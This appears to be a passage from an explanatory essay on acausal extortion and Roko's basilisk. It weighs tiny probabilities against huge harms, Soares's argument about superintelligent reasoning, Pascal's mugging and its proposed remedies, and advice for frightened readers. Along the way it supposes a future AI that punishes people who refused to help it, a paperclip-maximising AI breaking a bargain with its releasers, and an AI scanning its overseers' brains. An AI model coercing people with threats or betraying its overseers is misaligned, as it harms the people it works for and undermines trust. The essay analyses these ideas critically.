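- If it has measured its own behaviour and knows that it cooperates exactly half the time, its choice tells it nothing new. Cooperating is worth 0 and defecting 1.

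An AI that had studied itself closely could therefore agree with EDT and still act much like a CDT agent, even towards an exact copy of itself. It would usually have even less reason to treat its own choice as evidence about a distant threatener with a different design.

Predicting another agent is a separate ability. Two instances of Kimi tend to choose alike because they share weights, so neither has to predict the other. A threatener and its target could not rely on shared weights. When one LessWrong user asked three chatbots whether the user would take one box or two, all three correctly predicted one, though Gemini cited a blog post that did not exist. Always guessing "one box" would be right for about 90% of LessWrong users with a firm view, without any information about the individual. The threats in this debate require more than such a guess, because targets would have to detect a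 bluff.

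## How small a risk has to be before it can be ignored

AI systems that make acausal threats and carry them out may be very rare, but under the target's rule, the target weighs their rarity against the size of the harm. If the burden of complying (c) is 1 and the harm (H) is one billion, complying is the better choice when it lowers the chance of punishment by more than one in a billion.

Nobody can estimate such chances this precisely. The LessWrong user who gave Horosphere a best guess of one in ten billion allowed for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. If the threatened harm, H, is one billion, complying is worth 0.1 at the best guess, which is less than the burden of complying. It is worth only 0.001 at the bottom of the range, one in a trillion, but 10 at the top, one in 100 million, which is enough to justify complying. The range is therefore too wide to settle whether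 to comply, even before we allow for threats that would punish compliance.

A sceptic needs either a reason to think the chance is far lower than this or a reason not to act on such small chances.

### One chance in 10^24

One respondent to Horosphere quoted Nate Soares from an earlier argument. Somebody had asked Soares whether a superintelligence could push the chance that punishing them was worthwhile below one in 10^24, and he answered, "Flatly: yes." At that probability, complying would make sense only if the punishment were more than 10^24 times as bad as complying.

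The respondent may have been remembering Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which contains a very similar exchange with an imaginary opponent. There the subject is mercy rather than punishment. The opponent hopes that an AI that wants only paperclips will leave humanity a single star system, as its side of a bargain with the people who released it. Soares argues that the AI would gain nothing by keeping the bargain unless those people's decision had depended on whether it would. The opponent asks whether it could be so sure that their decision did not depend on this that even one star system, a minute fraction of the reachable universe, would not be worth giving up. Soares says yes, and adds that this takes only about 75 independent coin tosses' worth of evidence. (Seventy-five tosses can come out in about 4 × 10^22 ways, and 80 tosses in about 10^24.)

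The opponent objects that humans must have a better chance than that of telling a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one. Soares agrees, but replies that success would leave evidence. An AI could study the people who released it, perhaps with brain scans, and see whether they had examined the right parts of its code. If they had not, it could become extremely confident that its later choice had made no difference to their decision to release it.

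The argument from ignorance is weakest when punishment uses almost no resources, because punishing might then be worthwhile even if people detect bluffs only slightly better than chance. But the argument is stronger if the AI can examine each person who refused, because it could then punish only those who were able to tell whether it would follow through. It would lose nothing by sparing everyone else, since they would have acted the same way in any case.

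The chance of punishment can be this low because it depends on the AI's choice, which isn't random. If the AI sees nothing to gain from punishing someone, the only remaining risk is that a very capable agent misreads the evidence or fails to carry out its decision.

### Doubt about the argument itself

All of this assumes that Soares is right about how such an AI would reason. A very small probability estimate can be far too low if there is even a slight chance that its assumptions are wrong. For example, a fair coin has about a one in 10^24 chance of landing heads 80 times in a row. But if there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads, the chance of 80 heads is about one in a million.

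Doubt about a philosophical argument is rarely as small as one in 10^24. Someone that certain should be wrong about once in 10^24 similar judgements. At that error rate, if all eight billion people each made one such judgement every second, together they would make about one mistake every four million years.

Suppose a target is 99% confident in Soares's argument, and thinks that if it fails, complying would lower her chance of punishment by one in a million. Her overall estimate of the reduction is then 1% of one in a million, or one in 100 million. With H at one billion, complying is worth 10. Refusing would be the better choice only if she were more than 99.9% confident in the argument.

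*Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, calls a general version of this move "the nontrivial probability gambit". It quotes the view that if a model deserving 1% credence implies extremely high stakes, the stakes are high in expectation almost regardless of what the other models imply, unless opposite high stakes cancel them out.

That exception matters here because a flaw in Soares's argument would not by itself make any threat real. The example just assumed the figure of one in a million. To justify it, the target would need some reason to think that the other conditions for a working threat hold, and she would have to subtract the chance that complying gets her punished. If she can't tell whether the result is positive or negative, her doubts about Soares's argument give her no reason to comply, though she still can't rely on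 a figure as low as one in 10^24.

### Pascal's mugging

Many LessWrong users treat the basilisk as a case of Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky described in October 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

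The problem is most severe for an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Ten more bits make the mugger's story about a thousand times less likely, but they can multiply the number of victims by far more than a thousand, since even 3^^^^3 has a very short description. Yudkowsky thought that a person would dismiss the mugger, but worried that an AI built to reason this way might neglect the whole Earth because of such a threat.

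The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue in which the mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to perform magic the next day. The mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal cannot reject the offer by questioning whether infinite values make sense, as he could with the original wager.

The basilisk and the mugging both rely on huge stakes to outweigh a tiny chance. In an April 2026 post, Horosphere argues that they are otherwise different, because the mugger's story is one arbitrary fantasy among many, whereas a superintelligence is likely to appear. If Horosphere's estimate of more than one in a thousand were right, the comparison would fail, since people reasonably buy insurance against risks of that size.

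But the mugger plainly exists too, and it is still hard to believe that he can and will do what he says. The likely arrival of a superintelligence likewise meets only one of the conditions for a working threat. In one respect the mugger is more credible, since he has actually made a threat and a future AI has not. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that making the threat is some evidence that he will carry it out, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that someone who opens with an outrageous, profitable lie has lost the benefit of that presumption.

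Parts of the basilisk story are more plausible than the mugger's because the AI would want people's help, but a bluffing AI would want it too.

### Ways of refusing the mugger

The mugging relies on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value, which is usually sensible. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Expected utility maximization, the standard rule for choices involving risk, favours the second charity because it saves ten lives on average. Any rule that protects an agent from the mugger has to depart from this kind of reasoning in some cases.

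One option is bounded utility, which limits how bad an outcome can count as being. If nothing can be more than ten million times as bad as complying, the target can refuse whenever the net chance is below one in ten million, however extravagant the threat. The drawback is that near the limit, additional victims count for almost nothing. Suppose that the badness of n deaths is

10,000,000 × n / (n + 1,000,000).

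A billion deaths then score 9,990,010, and a trillion score 9,999,990. If an agent with these values expected a billion people to die, it would instead accept a gamble with a 0.2% chance of saving them all and a 99.8% chance of a trillion deaths, because the gamble's expected score is lower, at 9,979,990. This bound also wouldn't reassure Horosphere, whose estimate of one in a thousand is far above one in ten million.

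An agent could instead treat sufficiently small chances as zero. Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests there may be a principled reason for this, because such chances violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory. One common defence of the theory is that maximizing expected value does well over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win from a gamble that wins once in 10^24 attempts. Sotala admits that the threshold is still a bit arbitrary. Which risks fall below it also depends on how we divide them up. If the threshold is one in a million, a person would ignore each of 10,000 independent risks of one in ten million, although together they amount to about one in a thousand.

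Ignoring very small risks may work least well for the agents with the most reason to take acausal threats seriously. An AI that follows a logical decision theory might think it is choosing for a trillion similar agents at once. If each of them independently has a one in a billion chance of being punished, about a thousand will be, which the AI can hardly treat as negligible. But if the doubt is about whether acausal threats work at all, the risks aren't independent. Either many of the agents are in danger or none are, so the chance that any of them suffers remains small.

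Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of the mugger's claim by penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation. The penalty would make a simulation of 3^^^^3 people too unlikely to matter. He called it a hack, and asked whether it would also mean believing that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop needs less computation than real galaxies.

Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger. Interstice similarly advised Horosphere that it can be rational to fall back on common sense when an abstract argument is compelling but hard to evaluate, because anxiety can make a conclusion feel more plausible than it is. Horosphere replied that this means trusting the majority's intuitions over one's own on a subject that humans did not evolve to deal with.

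Distrusting strange arguments can also lead people to dismiss warnings that are true. This problem came up when Arnold discussed his post with readers. He thinks it at least moderately likely that AI will kill everyone this century, and believes that people should take this in and then do whatever seems right. But he conceded that the arguments for this danger and for acausal extortion probably seem similarly bewildering to many people at first, and that it is unclear when someone has thought enough about either.

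People can gather evidence about the dangers of AI by testing AI systems, but hardly anything they can observe today bears on whether a future AI would punish them for refusing a demand it never made. Distrust therefore seems the best response to acausal threats, even though it is a poor general rule. Here it means not acting on a calculation whose answer changes with guesses that nobody can check. People can still care about a trillion deaths and take some small risks seriously.

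### Advice for people who are frightened

When a frightened newcomer posted about the basilisk on LessWrong, which happened about once a month, other users often used to explain why there was no need to worry. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the newcomer would then reply with a special case that the explanation hadn't covered. Arnold came to think that no explanation really satisfies people in this state. Many are caught in an anxiety loop, and arguing about the threat mostly keeps it going.

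In another discussion, a frightened user said that advice to think about something else was like telling a depressed person to be happy. Someone replied with a different comparison. A depressed person may say that life is bad because of some particular thing. If a friend shows that they are wrong about it, they stay depressed, because that thing was never really the cause.

Arnold's advice is mostly ordinary. He recommends sleeping, eating well, spending time with friends, and exercising, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. He suggests asking a friend to take the subject seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. He also recommends talking to a therapist, and seeing a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical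 treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month. A reader added that a therapist does not have to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

Arnold calls all of this his first guesses. He had never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried, and he asked readers who had done so to describe what helped. He knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without worrying about extortion, which at least suggests that understanding the idea doesn't have to be distressing.

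He also argues that further worry cannot help, whether or not the threat is real. If acausal extortion doesn't work on people, worrying about it wastes time. If it somehow does, thinking about the threatener in detail would presumably make someone more vulnerable, so they should still stop.

This may not comfort someone who fears they have already thought about it too much, but worrying more would not help them either. Acting on the fear would be worse, because it could do real harm to them and others, and nobody can say whether it would make punishment more or less likely. A frightened person can let the subject go without settling the decision theory, and refusing the threat doesn't require them to do anything.

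### Whether to work on the problem now

Researchers face a different choice, because they can study a threat without giving in to it. Wei Dai argues that the problem could matter a great deal once advanced AI exists, which is a reason to study it. In the discussion of Arnold's post, another commenter said that many questions would be important if anyone could do something about them, but are unimportant in practice because "we do not have an attack". The commenter acknowledged that this question might be unusually neglected.

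Suppose solving acausal extortion would be worth 1,000 units, and a year's research has one chance in 100,000 of solving it. The year is then worth 0.01 units on average. A year spent on a problem worth 10 units, with one chance in 100 of success, is worth 0.1 units, or ten times as much. Raising the value of solving extortion to a million units would reverse the ranking, but that would make up for a tiny chance with a larger number, as Pascal's mugger does. A good case for research therefore needs some identifiable way to make progress.

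Soares's post gives a reason to put other work first. He argues that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify that it would keep a bargain could probably build an AI that did what they wanted without a bargain. Telling a real acausal threat from a bluff would require a similar understanding of an AI's reasoning. Research on understanding and aligning AI is useful in any case, and it may be needed before much progress can be made on extortion. People could then leave the harder questions to later AI systems, if those systems are good enough at philosophy to be trusted with them.

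Leaving AIs to decide how much weight to give tiny chances of enormous harm would be riskier. An AI could meet a Pascal's mugger as soon as people start using it, and how it weighs such chances will also affect how it handles acausal threats. Researchers can study this question without examining any blackmailer in detail, but they have not settled it. Two posts from October 2025, eighteen years after Yudkowsky raised the problem, link to *Pascal's Mugging*, one about thresholds and the other about bounded utility.
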